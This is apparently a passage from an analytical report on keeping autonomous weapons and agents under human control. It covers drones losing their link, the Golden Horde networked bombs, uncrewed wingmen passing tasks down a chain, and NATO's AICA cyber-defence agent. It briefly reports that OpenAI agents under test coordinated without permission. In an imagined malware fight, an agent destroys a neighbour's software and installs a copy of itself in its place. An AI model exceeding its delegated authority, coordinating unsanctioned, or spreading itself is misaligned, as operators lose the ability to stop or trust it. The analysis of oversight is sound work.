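A drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour and has a 60-second limit on flying without a link can travel about 1.7 kilometres after losing it, ignoring wind. If a jammer covers the last 500 metres before a tank, the drone needs at least 18 seconds to get through, so a ten-second limit would let the jammer stop the attack. But a longer limit leaves more time for the scene to change. In 36 seconds a person can walk about 50 metres, enough to reach the target from well outside the blast.

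A geographic limit suits longer flights better. It confines the drone to an area that people have checked, such as a stretch of front line without inhabited villages. An expert quoted by UNN warns that a drone flying 200 kilometres by itself could develop an error and endanger friendly forces or civilians. But a boundary works only if the drone can determine its position, and the jamming that cuts the link often blocks satellite navigation too. If the drone's estimate of its position drifts by 2 percent of the distance flown, after 200 kilometres it could be four kilometres outside the area while its computer places it inside. The boundary therefore needs a margin that grows with the length of the flight.

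An abort rule responds to what the drone senses. A rule to break off when the camera loses the target is feasible and would deal with the lorry behind the barn, but it would also let some real targets escape behind smoke or trees. A rule to break off when a civilian appears would be far more valuable, but it depends on telling civilians from combatants, which Bondar considers an unsolved problem. A cruder rule, which aborts when any unexpected person comes near the vehicle, might be workable. It would be of little use against infantry, and soldiers who learned of it could protect a tank by standing next to it.

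If a pilot has already locked the drone on to a vehicle, the best compromise seems to be a short time limit and an abort if the drone loses the target, since neither relies on satellite navigation or on recognising civilians. If the drone searches an area by itself, time and distance matter less than what else is in the area. It then needs at least a geographic limit, which protects civilians only if somebody has reliable, recent information that none are inside it.

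Any limit should also be independent of the software whose failure it guards against. A boundary stored in the Shadow's autopilot might have failed along with the autopilot's instructions to return. A smaller fuel load would have limited how far the drone could fly even then, in line with Blowers, Harney and Wehner's rule about reach. The Shadow can fly for nine hours, far longer than it needs to cross the 77 miles within which its crew could control it, though crews use that endurance to circle over a target.

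A drone that breaks off an attack to stay within a limit still needs somewhere to land. An FPV drone in this position is carrying a live warhead, may not have enough battery to return, and can't receive directions from its crew. It needs a fail-safe, such as disarming the warhead and descending into a field that the crew picked before launch. If the crew didn't pick a field, the drone will come down wherever its battery runs out.

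## Networked bombs that follow pre-approved plays

An agent following a schema, the third tier of the NATO model, has to wait for off-board data, unlike a drone with terminal guidance. The NATO model's example is a missile aimed beyond the horizon with targeting data from a satellite.

Suppose that a ship fires such a missile at an enemy vessel 200 kilometres away. At 250 metres a second, the flight takes 800 seconds, or a little over 13 minutes. A vessel moving at 15 metres a second can travel 12 kilometres in that time. If the missile's seeker can search only five kilometres around the expected position, the position at launch isn't good enough, and the missile needs a newer one on the way. The oldest position it can use on arrival is given by

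greatest age of the data = search distance ÷ target speed

which here is about 333 seconds, or five and a half minutes.

A missile can wait for data in its tube, but it can't wait for long after launch. A weapon in the air comes down somewhere whether or not the data arrive, so its designers need a default action, even though Kott and colleagues describe the schema as a tier where none is possible. The US Air Force had to choose a default for Golden Horde, a programme that tested bombs able to exchange data in flight.

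### What a play contains

The Air Force selected Golden Horde in 2019 as one of its Vanguard programmes, which fast-track promising research. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) and its contractors took the Small Diameter Bomb, a glide bomb without an engine, and added a radio, a processor and a seeker that detects GPS jammers.

AFRL's *Golden Horde Colosseum* defines a play as a collaborative behaviour that the group of bombs turns on or off when preset conditions hold. A playbook is a collection of plays. For example, if two bombs are within reach of an approved radar site, a play might have them adjust their paths to hit it at the same moment. The software selects a play during flight, but people write the playbook and approve it for the mission beforehand.

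The bombs also carry rules of engagement, which a mission planner loads before launch. The rules list acceptable options, forbid certain actions and specify what to do if the software finds no acceptable option. Under AFRL's rules, the bombs may engage only targets or "specific target groups" that a human operator selected during planning. According to Janes' *AFRL completes first Golden Horde collaborative weapon demonstration*, the software can't violate its rules of engagement or create new plays.

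How much the human has decided depends on how the target group is defined. If the group is a list of six launchers at known positions, a person has chosen each one, but if it is any launcher of a certain type in a valley, the software makes part of the choice. AFRL doesn't specify how narrow a group has to be.

For a play to work, each bomb needs data on what the other bombs have detected and which targets they are taking. The processor must then pass the chosen coordinates to the bomb's navigation system, which steers it. Writing the plays was also difficult. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported before the first flight test, more than a year into development, that the Air Force was still working out how to create the playbooks.

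### The flight tests

On 15 December 2020, an F-16 released two bombs. AFRL (2021) reports that they quickly began communicating with each other and detected a GPS jammer. Their rules gave the jammer a lower priority than other targets, so the software selected the two highest-priority targets. However, an incorrect software load kept the guidance commands from reaching the navigation systems. Without new coordinates, both bombs hit a fail-safe location.

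Janes instead describes the fault as a failure to send targeting updates from one bomb to the other. AFRL's account is more convincing because AFRL led the work and the bombs had already collaborated over the radio to select their targets. The break was therefore probably inside each bomb, between the processor that chose the target and the steering system. The Reaper that flew an outdated route in May 2017 had a similar gap between the part that appeared to work and the part that controlled the flight.

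The fail-safe seems to have worked because the navigation system already had a location to fly to and needed no further message. A place where a bomb can do no harm is easy to choose on a test range but may be much harder to find near a town, where a field that was empty during planning may have people in it when the bomb arrives.

The team fixed the software, checked it in simulations with real hardware and released four bombs on 19 February 2021. AFRL reports that the bombs identified a target that appeared during the mission, divided several targets among themselves and struck them at coordinated times.

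The last test took place on 25 May 2021 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. One F-16 released four bombs and another released two. AFRL (2021) reports that a ground station joined the radio network and sent an order to attack a new high-priority target. Two bombs made a synchronized attack on one location, and two others attacked separate targets. According to Eglin Air Force Base's *Golden Horde completes final test flight*, the bombs hit every planned target.

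Ten of the 12 bombs in the three tests therefore appear to have done what the team wanted. This is good evidence that the method can work, but there were too few flights to estimate how often it would fail. AFRL's announcements also don't mention anybody jamming the bombs' own radios or sending them false data, as an enemy would try to do.

The ground station's order shows that a person could redirect the bombs after release. AFRL doesn't mention an order to call off an attack, although a planner could presumably include a harmless location among the alternative targets. If a bomb glides 60 kilometres at 250 metres a second, the operator has at most four minutes to notice a problem and get an order to the bomb, which will otherwise stay on course.

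### What became of Golden Horde

The Air Force had also planned to add the technology to a decoy that confuses enemy air defences, but had cancelled the decoy flights by the time of the second bomb test. In June 2021 General Arnold Bunch, who led Air Force Materiel Command, said that Golden Horde would not yet become a program of record, a programme with its own established place in the budget. Defense News' *US Air Force completes tests of swarming munitions* reported that the bombs would not become operational weapons. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Despite Golden Horde Success, USAF Not Ready* reported that Bunch thought parts of the technology might be useful elsewhere.

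AFRL moved the work to a simulated environment called the Colosseum, where developers could test their software without dropping expensive bombs. Six companies received contracts to compete there, alongside a university institute and a government team (Sprague, 2021, *AFRL, Defense Innovation Unit launch new phase of Golden Horde Vanguard program*). In 2022, small drones stood in for the weapons in live flights, while a computer simulated many more.

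Officials gave different accounts of Golden Horde's future. In November 2022 Kristen Baldwin, a senior Air Force official, said that it was closing and would feed into a new programme for uncrewed aircraft that accompany crewed fighters, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. That month Major General Scott Jobe called Golden Horde a distinct effort whose technology was only partly applicable to such aircraft. The War Zone's *How The Air Force Is Using Small Drones To Prove Big Capabilities* cites both views and 2024 budget documents that transferred Golden Horde to the office responsible for weapons. The Air Force still leaves every decision to release a weapon from the uncrewed aircraft to a human operator, according to DVIDS's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026).

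### Miller's Playbook method

AFRL compares its plays to those in American football, where a coach calls a play and each player already knows what to do. In *Delegation Architectures*, Miller had used the same comparison for Playbook, a system that would let one person direct several uncrewed vehicles without steering each of them. He distinguishes five kinds of instruction that an operator can combine.

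| Instruction | Example | What the machine must do |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Put this airfield out of action | Achieve it by any available means, or report that it can't |
| Plan | Fly an airfield-denial mission | Follow the plan, or report that it can't |
| Prohibition | Don't fly through this valley | Avoid it if possible, or report that it can't |
| Requirement | Meet at this point afterwards | Do it if possible, or report that it can't |
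| Policy | Give urgent messages priority on the network | Produce the most valuable result under the policy |

In a prototype for planning missions by uncrewed combat aircraft, the operator first chooses one of three plays: interdiction, airfield denial or suppressing air defences. For airfield denial, the operator must also provide a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. The software already includes the steps of flying to the airfield, attacking it and leaving, so the operator doesn't need to specify them.

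The operator can then let a planning program fill in the rest or adjust the play themselves, for example by choosing whether the aircraft fly in formation and how high they climb after take-off. The program checks whether the plan is feasible and reports problems, such as a target too far away for the available fuel. Another component makes small adjustments as the aircraft carry out the plan.

An operator could create a workable plan for several aircraft with as few as five selections. This can save effort, but it leaves most of the details to the program, and the operator may not understand all of them. They might, for example, approve a route without noticing that it passes over a friendly unit. The operator can adjust the details, but this helps only if they know which ones need attention.

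Miller also wanted a version that could monitor a mission in progress and report when equipment failures, headwinds or enemy action made the plan unlikely to work. Such reports help only if someone can receive them and respond. A glide bomb may have no working link to an operator and has only minutes left in the air, so Golden Horde's rules have to specify in advance what the bomb should do when it finds no acceptable option.

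### Instructions for events nobody foresaw

Miller proposed policies for situations in which commanders have to give instructions well in advance and can't predict what will happen. A policy assigns values to possible outcomes, and the software adds them up to compare its options:

score of an option = sum of the values of all the policy rules that apply to it

He describes using this method to allocate space on battlefield communication networks, not to choose targets. If it were used to choose targets, a bomb's policy might give ten points for destroying a missile launcher and subtract six for an explosion near a village. Attacking a launcher beside the village would score four points and doing nothing would score zero, so the software would attack. A flat prohibition on explosions near villages would rule out the attack however valuable the launcher was.

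Prohibitions are therefore better suited to limits that nobody wants the software to trade away. In Miller's scheme, though, even a prohibition applies only "if possible". Golden Horde's rules of engagement are meant to be stricter, but software can only apply rules using the data it has, so a bomb with a wrong map could hit the village without breaking the rule.

### Stale and false data

Waiting for outside data makes an attack safer only if the data are still correct when the weapon uses them. For a moving target, engineers can use the formula above to set a maximum age for the data and have the weapon reject anything older. The weapon has to measure age from when a sensor made the observation, because a relay station may send a ten-minute-old position in a message that is only a second old.

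A fixed target is harder in one respect, because old targeting data can still give its correct position but omit people who have since arrived. A bridge will be at the same coordinates tomorrow, but a bus may have just driven onto it. If the maximum age of the data depended on the target's speed, data on a bridge would never expire. The planner therefore needs a separate limit on the age of information about nearby civilians and friendly forces.

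False data can come from an enemy or from a mistake. Encryption and authentication make it difficult for an enemy to forge a message from a satellite or ground station, but they don't help if the satellite has photographed a wooden decoy. Golden Horde's seeker gives an enemy another way to deceive the bombs, because a cheap jammer can be put almost anywhere. The rules used in the first test gave the jammer a low priority, so it didn't draw the bombs away. If planners had ranked jammers first, an enemy could have used one to influence which of the approved targets the bombs went to.

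Comparing several sources can catch some errors. In the report by Kott and colleagues, Thomas and Drašar suggest running three versions of an agent and following the majority. If each version is wrong one time in ten, and their errors are independent, at least two are wrong with a probability of

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or about one time in 36. But if a single decoy fools all three, they are wrong together and the vote achieves nothing. Bombs with identical seekers are likely to share mistakes, as the two Patriot batteries may have done before they shot down Lieutenant White. A camera and a radar looking at the same object would provide a better check than six copies of one sensor.

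Off-board data may also come from another machine that has already decided what to engage. *Inside the Army's Golden Shield Counter-Drone System* (Host, 2026) describes an April 2026 Army demonstration in which an autonomous sensor on one platform detected and classified an enemy drone, then sent data and an engagement order to an autonomous weapon on another. The weapon received outside information, as a schema requires, but unless it can check the classification, it will repeat any mistake the sensor makes.

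### Missing data and approval in advance

Because a schema stops when data are missing, an enemy who can block messages can prevent the attack. Thomas and Drašar expect a lost connection to severely impair agents that rely on their links to act as a group. This was a problem for Golden Horde, which AFRL intended partly for areas with very poor communications.

An earlier plan relied even more on communications. DSIAC's *The Air Force Wants to Unleash a Robotic Golden Horde on Adversaries* gives the example of three missiles heading for the same target. If the first destroyed it, the other two would look for targets they could still reach and recommend them to a human, who could approve or reject the change. In AFRL's later description, people approve the targets and rules before launch, so the bombs can change targets without further approval.

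A person who approves attacks during the flight can use current information, but needs a working link and enough time to judge each request. Approving attacks in advance avoids both requirements, but the person has to judge a set of possible attacks without knowing which will take place. If six bombs can each attack any of four targets, there are 4⁶, or 4,096, ways to assign them, even without considering timing. No planner will inspect them all, so in practice the planner approves each target and the rules for dividing targets among the bombs, and relies on testing to find harmful combinations.

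Planners could reduce the risk by requiring each bomb to receive a message confirming the approval shortly before it strikes. If the message didn't arrive, the bomb would fly to its fail-safe location. This would give people a last chance to stop the attack, but the enemy could also stop it by jamming the radio. An expiry time loaded before take-off would work despite jamming and prevent strikes based on the oldest approvals. But it would make the bombs useless if the aircraft carrying them arrived too late, and it wouldn't protect people who entered the target area after the planner last checked it.

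## Handing tasks to uncrewed wingmen and other agents

Golden Horde's planners had to approve the bombs' choices before take-off. A fighter pilot with an uncrewed wingman can give it a task during the flight, using current information, and can change the task later if the radio still works. Here a person delegates to a machine, but in the fourth tier of the NATO model, a machine hands the task to a person or another agent.

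Pilots delegate mainly to save attention, and they can usually choose a quiet moment to do it. An agent hands a task to a person because it lacks some ability the task needs, and this may happen when that person is busiest.

### What the delegator hands over and keeps

Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998), in *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems*, argued that autonomy should be defined in terms of different kinds and levels of delegation. On this view, judging how autonomous a wingman is requires knowing what the pilot has handed over. A task combines an action with the result it should produce, and the delegator can specify either or both.

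| What the pilot hands over | Example of an order | What the aircraft decides | What the pilot keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action | Fly west at 30,000 feet | How to move the control surfaces | The route and the reason for it |
| The choice of means | Search this valley for radars | The route, height and sensor | The decision to search there |
| The goal | Keep radars from tracking the strike aircraft | Which radars matter and what to do about them | The limits, and the right to cancel |

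The last two orders are examples of open delegation, in which the receiver chooses or adapts a plan, finds local information and solves problems by itself. Miller's Playbook allows orders at all these levels. Open delegation is useful when the aircraft can detect things that the pilot can't, but for the same reason the pilot may be unable to check its choices.

The agent that receives a task can also change its scope. Falcone and Castelfranchi's *Levels of delegation and levels of adoption* describes a contractor that narrows or expands what its client delegated. Suppose a pilot asks a wingman to photograph a radar, and the software infers that the pilot wants the radar out of action and jams it too. This would be a "collaborative conflict", which comes from the contractor's willingness to help. The jamming might warn the enemy of an attack. Following orders literally is usually safer, but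 an aircraft that photographed the radar and ignored a missile launcher beside it would be of little use.

*Agility, Automation, and Autonomy* (Alberts, 2017) describes the design and operation of autonomous systems as a delegation of decision rights. Engineers therefore delegate some of these rights years before a pilot gives any order. The pilot can cancel a task but can't easily change how the software interprets "search".

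### What the pilot orders and what the software decides

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. In June 2026 the service ordered two designs into production, the FQ-42A from General Atomics and the FQ-44 from Anduril (the prototypes' names start with a Y, as in YFQ-42A). It plans to have 500 CCA by 2032.

A fighter pilot has little attention to spare for a second aircraft. In October 2025, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to control an MQ-20, an older General Atomics drone. SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots* reports that a General Atomics vice president admitted it is hard to manage a tablet while flying a jet and operating its weapons. A second test, in February 2026, replaced that setup with government software running on the F-22, and the pilot ordered the drone to fly patrols and respond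 to simulated threats.

In October 2026 an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A. According to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*, the pilot sent broad instructions, and the aircraft's software worked out the manoeuvres and carried out simulated combat tasks. The pilot could presumably send a new order at any time while the link worked.

It is less settled what a wingman should do when it loses its communications link. Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone* lists electronic interference and interrupted communications among the conditions the Air Force still has to test. A sensible default would depend on the task. An aircraft on patrol could continue for a few minutes, while one flying close to a crewed fighter should probably move away first.

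Broad orders also make it harder for a pilot to recognise a mistake. In War on the Rocks' *A Rulebook for Surprises*, a CCA test pilot describes the first live flight of the shared autonomy software on one of these aircraft. The agent had to hold a height and speed inside an area on a map and decide which way to turn to stay there. It turned inappropriately, and the test pilot commanded a heading planned beforehand to reduce the risk of a mid-air collision.

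The test pilot nevertheless argues that operators should not treat every unexpected manoeuvre as a fault. If one corner of a patrol area becomes unavailable, for example, the agent may cut across the area to cover more ground, where a human would adjust the route. An operator who cancelled every unfamiliar manoeuvre would turn open delegation back into detailed control. But judging a manoeuvre takes time, and there may be none when two aircraft are on converging paths. The better rule is to override at once when a collision is possible, and to let the agent continue while assessing its manoeuvre only when waiting would do little harm.

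### Who authorizes weapons

The Air Force leaves weapon release on CCAs to a human operator, but under that rule either the operator or the aircraft could select the target. The test pilot expects that an agent could one day control everything from engine start to the return to base except target selection and weapon use. If the aircraft selected the target and the pilot only approved the release, the pilot would be in much the same position as the Patriot crews.

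An order such as "deal with the air defences" could blur the boundary further, since it covers finding a target, choosing it and firing at it. A safer design would treat the order only as permission to search and require a separate approval for each shot. If the aircraft had no communications link, it would then hold its fire. Each approval would also need to name the target, because a general permission to fire would let the aircraft switch to another target after the pilot had looked at the first.

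### What the flights had shown by December 2026

The YFQ-44A carried out a live-fire test in July 2026. In November a YFQ-42A became the first CCA to launch an air-to-air missile from an internal weapons bay, after tests of the data link and of the aircraft's ability to execute operator commands (Singsit, 2026, *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*). The missile was fired at a digital target (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*). The launch is good evidence that the aircraft can release a missile, but it tells us little about identifying a real aircraft in a crowded sky.

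CCAs using Hivemind software also flew in formation and executed tactics for fighting aircraft beyond visual range, according to *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026). Flying together requires the aircraft to share some information, though not necessarily to assign one another tasks.

*USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reports that two aircraft of each type had flown from Nevada to Florida for Emerald Flag, a harder test in which they would operate with crewed fighters in a larger force. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, of the unit preparing CCAs for service, wanted to answer basic questions there, including "Does the button I push to say 'target' work properly?"

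By early December, the Air Force had shown that a pilot could give one aircraft a broad order and the aircraft could act on it under test conditions. The October flight involved a single YFQ-44A, so it couldn't test what happens when several aircraft need the same pilot, or when one passes its task to another.

### One task along a chain

Suppose that at 14:00 a pilot orders a wingman, A, to find radars in a valley and watch them until 14:30, staying south of a river. At 14:12 A finds one. At 14:20 A runs low on fuel, sends a second wingman, B, the message "Watch the radar at these coordinates for 30 minutes," and flies home.

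The pilot chose A for the job and may never have agreed to let it recruit another aircraft. B was guarding a different fighter, whose pilot has now lost a wingman and may not know it. Low fuel triggered the handover, and A's software made the decision using A's estimate of what B could spare.

The limits have changed as well. The message left out the river boundary, so B crosses the river for a better view. It will also stay until 14:50 because its 30 minutes started when it received the task. If every aircraft in a chain restarts the clock, a half-hour permission can last for hours. B also carries a jammer, and the pilot never thought to forbid jamming because A couldn't do it.

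At 14:25 the pilot learns that friendly troops are approaching the radar and orders A to cancel the task. A confirms the cancellation, and the pilot reasonably concludes that the valley is clear. Alberts describes the same mistake in human organizations. Case studies and anecdotal evidence suggest that when a different command arrangement has replaced the one they chose, commanders and their staffs usually still believe theirs is working as intended.

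The pilot could stop B within seconds by sending it a direct order, but only if the pilot knows that B has the task. Otherwise A has to forward the cancellation, which adds another link that can fail. If each link works nine times in ten and the failures are independent, the chance that a cancellation gets through is

0.9ⁿ

where *n* is the number of links. It is 81 percent for two links and about 59 percent for five. In practice one jammer may block several links together, so the calculation is only a rough guide. If B loses communications altogether, it carries on until 14:50, since that is the only limit it received.

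A chain can form without anybody planning it. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI agents being tested in July 2026 had coordinated with one another without permission. On a battlefield, a chain could also span organizations. The US services want to exchange control of their CCAs during operations, so a Navy operator might take over an aircraft along with a task that an Air Force pilot gave it.

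### Limits on what an agent may pass on

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, propose a "delegation envelope", the set of actions that an agent may take without asking. They define it as

D = {a ∈ A : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)}

Here A is the set of actions available to the agent, a is one of them, and ∧ means "and". The action must meet four conditions: it fits the meaning of the task (σ), relies on acceptable evidence (ε), uses a permitted method (π) and has proper authority (ι). An action that fails any of these is outside the envelope, and the agent must refer the matter to someone else or do nothing. If an action is on the boundary, the agent must ask. In the paper's main example, travel software may reserve a fare but not buy an international ticket.

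B would meet all four conditions by photographing the radar from south of the river. If B photographed it from the north, it would be using a forbidden route and would fail the condition on method, even with the right radar, good data and a valid order.

Software often can't be certain that a condition holds, so a second version of the definition uses probabilities. It permits an action only if

Pr(all four conditions hold) ≥ α(R(a))

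where R(a) measures how serious the action is and α is a threshold that never falls as seriousness rises. Suppose that each condition holds with a probability of 0.97, independently of the others. The chance that all four hold is 0.97⁴, or about 0.89. That would be enough for a photograph with a threshold of 0.8, but not for jamming with a threshold of 0.99. To reach 0.99, each condition would need a probability of about 0.9975.

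One of their results is that if the conditions become stricter and the list of available actions stays the same, the new envelope always lies inside the old one. A chain of agents that may add limits but never remove them therefore can't extend the original permission. But the result doesn't hold when a new tool becomes available, as B's jammer did. An order meant to be passed on should therefore list what the receiver may do, because a list of prohibitions written for A will miss whatever only B can do.

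Armesto and Kolb also show that permission for each step doesn't imply permission for the whole sequence. A company might allow an employee to draft payments and to approve payments, but not to do both for the same payment. Similarly, commanders might want one aircraft to identify a target and another to confirm it. If A passes both jobs to B, every step is still permitted, but B identifies and confirms the target with the same sensor.

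The proposal is a conceptual framework from two employees of a software company, who outline tests but report no results. It also assumes that somebody can write good conditions, since an envelope makes an institution's rules easier to inspect but doesn't improve them. The probabilities may come from the same software whose judgement the envelope should limit, in which case an overconfident agent would be allowed to do more.

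For the two wingmen, an order that included a fixed end time, a list of permitted actions and whether A could pass the task on would prevent much of the trouble. Any agent that accepted the task would also have to notify the original pilot. These requirements would make each message longer and require transmissions that radio silence may forbid. If no agent can notify the pilot, it would be safer to bar them from passing on any task more serious than observation.

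### When the agent misjudges its own ability

The fourth tier works only if the agent notices when it can't do a task. It may easily detect a disconnected camera but miss a fogged lens, because the camera still produces pictures. Asking for help unnecessarily is less dangerous each time than missing a problem, but it can wear out the person who answers.

An agent given 1,000 tasks might be unable to do 50 of them. If it judges its own ability correctly nine times in ten, it asks for help with 45 of those 50 and wrongly attempts the other five. It also asks for help with 95 of the 950 tasks it could have done. About two-thirds of its 140 requests are unnecessary, and an operator who learns this may start to ignore them.

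*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) warns that an agent erodes trust if it pauses to ask for human input too often or too vaguely. The paper distinguishes these pauses, which the agent starts, from checkpoints, where work stops at a fixed step however confident the agent is. Checkpoints suit weapon release because they don't depend on the agent's self-assessment. They are too slow for routine flying, where an automatic backup such as Auto GCAS can guard against some errors without human input.

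Pilots can misjudge the agent too. The test pilot points out that an agent trained for close air support in a rectangular area may adapt more easily to a strike mission than to close air support in a differently shaped area. A human pilot would probably find the change of shape trivial. Planners should therefore compare the day's tasks with what the agent has trained on, not with what a person finds difficult.

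### When the receiver has no time

Whether a pilot can answer requests for help depends on how many arrive and how long each takes:

share of attention = aircraft × requests per minute × minutes per request

If four aircraft each send the pilot one request every five minutes, and each request takes 45 seconds to answer, the pilot spends 60 percent of the time answering. With seven aircraft the share is 105 percent, so the queue keeps growing. The 60 percent is an average, and a jammer or a missile attack may cause all four aircraft to send requests at once, while the pilot is trying to survive the same attack.

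Major General Cain Baker, who commands the US Army's aviation centre, wants drones that avoid a threat without calling the cockpit about every sighting. In Defense Daily's *U.S. Army Aviation Center of Excellence Wants Recon Drones With Multiple Sensors*, he compares them to scout helicopter crews, who knew what he needed and didn't call him every two seconds. But those crews had trained with the pilots they served and could tell which news was worth an interruption.

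Sending the task to another machine spares the pilot, but Safin and Balta note that it raises the system's autonomy because an agent replaces a person. The second machine may also be short of fuel, weapons or computing time. *Delegation as a communicative act* distinguishes delegation that the receiver can refuse, like a request, from delegation that it can't, like an order. An agent in trouble should normally make a request, since it can't know everything the receiver is doing.

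The sender should keep the task until the receiver accepts it. If the acceptance gets lost, the sender may carry on or find a third aircraft, and two aircraft will do the same job. This wastes some fuel if the job is to take a photograph, but in an attack a second missile could arrive after rescuers have reached the scene. For attacks, the default should therefore be that neither aircraft fires until the pilot has confirmed which one has the task. The sender also needs a fail-safe in case nobody accepts, as does a cyber-defence agent whose call for help goes unanswered.

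### Who answers for an error

If B's jamming alerts the enemy and the troops come under fire, several people will have contributed. The pilot gave an incomplete order, the engineers designed a message that left out the limit at the river, and a commander approved the aircraft for use together. The engineers may work for different companies. AVweb's *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts* lists six companies that the Air Force selected to compete for mission software, so an aircraft running one company's software might have to interpret a task from another's.

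Safin and Balta, writing about public offices, argue that greater independence makes the chain between a decision and a human decision-maker longer and harder to see. Recording the time, limits and recipient of each handover would help investigators reconstruct that chain. But a record can't make someone responsible if no rule assigned responsibility beforehand.

The test pilot wants Air Force manuals to define what operators answer for as conditions change, and warns that operators will otherwise have no reason to take responsibility for the aircraft. The pilot who gave the original order can fairly answer for it and for any handover they approved, but it would be unfair to blame them for a handover that nobody reported and that they couldn't have stopped. Whoever allowed A to recruit other aircraft without telling the pilot should answer for what B did next.

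## NATO's design for an autonomous cyber-defence agent

An uncrewed wingman that can't finish a task may be able to hand it to another aircraft. A program that defends a vehicle's computers against malware may have no contact with anyone who could help, because the enemy is jamming the radio or the vehicle has to stay silent. The NATO research group that held the 2017 workshop designed the Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) for this situation. The group published a first version of the design in 2018 and a major revision in September 2019.

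*Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron et al., 2019) describes a scenario in which malware is already in at least one computer on a single vehicle, ship or drone. On an ordinary network, sensors would send data to a central site, where specialists would diagnose the problem and repair it remotely. That doesn't work without a dependable link, and the crew, if there is one, rarely has the skill or time to do it instead. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent* (Kott, 2023) adds that sophisticated malware may cut or fake the vehicle's communications as one of its first actions. If they are faked, the vehicle could appear healthy to a remote specialist.

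AICA therefore has to find and defeat malware mostly by itself, though it should follow human orders when they reach it. It protects only the computers, so other systems have to detect when the vehicle starts to steer off the road.

### Five functions

In its first step, sensing and world state identification, AICA compares system logs, network traffic and checks on important files with a record of normal operation. In one scenario, malware enters a vehicle's control computer during maintenance, then spreads to the battle management system and the radio. The agent detects the unusual connections and a changed file, but not the original infection or the takeover of the radio. After the takeover, an order that arrives by radio could come from the enemy, so the agent has to authenticate orders before carrying them out.

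Planning and action selection work together. The planner uses one function to list the feasible actions in a given state and another to predict the states each action could lead to. It applies them in turn to build a tree of possible futures. For example, a vehicle in combat might have an altered system file and be sending an unfamiliar radio signal. The agent could do nothing, shut down one radio or shut down the whole computer system. Shutting down the radio might leave the file altered and make a weapon malfunction. Such trees grow quickly. If every state allows ten actions and every action has three possible results, four steps produce 30⁴, or 810,000, branches, so the agent has to discard most of them early.

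The action selector compares the plans with the agent's goals, such as protecting the crew, keeping data intact and completing the mission. In combat it takes one of the first plans it receives, while in a parked vehicle it can wait for better ones. Action execution then carries out the plan, checks its effects and adjusts it. Collaboration and negotiation connect the agent with other agents, a command node or a human operator, and learning updates the agent's knowledge from experience.

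All four tiers of the NATO model appear in this design. According to Kott, AICA may have to fall back on simple "condition-action" rules, which are reflexes, when there is no time for planning. A rule might restore a system file from a backup as soon as the file's contents change. This rule needs only the agent's own data, and no distant operator could stop it in time. At the other end of the model, an agent can delegate a slow task to a neighbouring agent, which may start it at once, finish its own work first or refuse.

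The middle tiers are harder to tell apart. If an agent finds a suspicious application, it asks the command node whether to delete it. If it receives an authenticated reply, it checks that it can carry out the order and reports the result. If no reply comes, it decides locally. This behaviour fits the schema tier because the agent waits for outside information, but it also fits the subroutine tier because the agent can act without it. However, a subroutine's default is supposed to be known beforehand, whereas AICA's planner may work out a new response on the spot, so an operator who knows every default may still not know what the agent will do.

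### Destructive actions and the fail-safe

AICA may delete or quarantine software. Kott and colleagues concede that this could break a friendly computer or destroy important data, and they weigh that risk against the deaths the malware might cause. Their main safeguard is to allow destructive actions only on the computer where the agent runs, and only under rules of engagement.

This limits the agent's reach, as Blowers, Harney and Wehner use the term, but not necessarily its impact. An agent on the computer that controls a vehicle's engine can stop the vehicle without accessing any other computer. Designers would also need to protect specific programs on each computer, perhaps by storing a clean copy that the agent can't alter.

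*Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems* (Theron, Kott and colleagues, 2018) lists further ways to keep the agent from harming its own side. The agent can call a human supervisor, move to another computer if it is under attack, enter a fail-safe mode, or destroy itself when nothing else is possible. Self-destruction prevents an enemy from using a captured agent, but it leaves the computer undefended, so malware might remove the agent by faking a hopeless situation. The 2019 release still lists when and how the fail-safe should operate as a research problem.

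### Twenty-eight seconds of a fight with malware

In an appendix to the report by Kott and colleagues, De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott describe an imaginary fight. Blue-17 is a defensive agent on a friendly device, such as an Android phone, and Red-35 is the malware that infects the device. Blue-19 and Blue-23 are agents on neighbouring devices. The times are illustrative. The tiers in the table are an interpretation, since the appendix doesn't assign any.

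| Seconds | Event | Closest tier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Blue-17 starts watching network traffic and logs | Reflex routine |
| 0.1 | Red-35 infects the device, and Blue-17 doesn't notice | None (enemy action) |
| 0.2 | Red-35 starts work, and Blue-17 detects suspicious activity | Reflex routine |
| 0.22 | Blue-17 asks the command node for instructions | Schema |
| 3 | With no reply, it asks Blue-19 and Blue-23 for advice | Schema |
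| 5 | Both neighbours receive the request | Schema |
| 10 | Blue-17 stops waiting and chooses another course | Subroutine, by default |
| 12 | It blocks or redirects Red-35's communications | Subroutine, by default |
| 23 | A reply from Blue-23 arrives with an invalid signature, and Blue-17 rejects it | Reflex routine |
| 28 | Blue-17 quarantines or destroys Blue-23's software | Subroutine without an order |
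| 28.3 | It installs a copy of itself in Blue-23's place | Subroutine without an order |

Blue-17 consults its neighbours but keeps the task, so this is not delegation. Its own sensors supply the evidence against Red-35. The command node has 11.8 seconds to reply between the request and the block. A human would probably need longer, since the veto in the earlier example took 19 seconds. When communications fail, Blue-17 acts without a reply.

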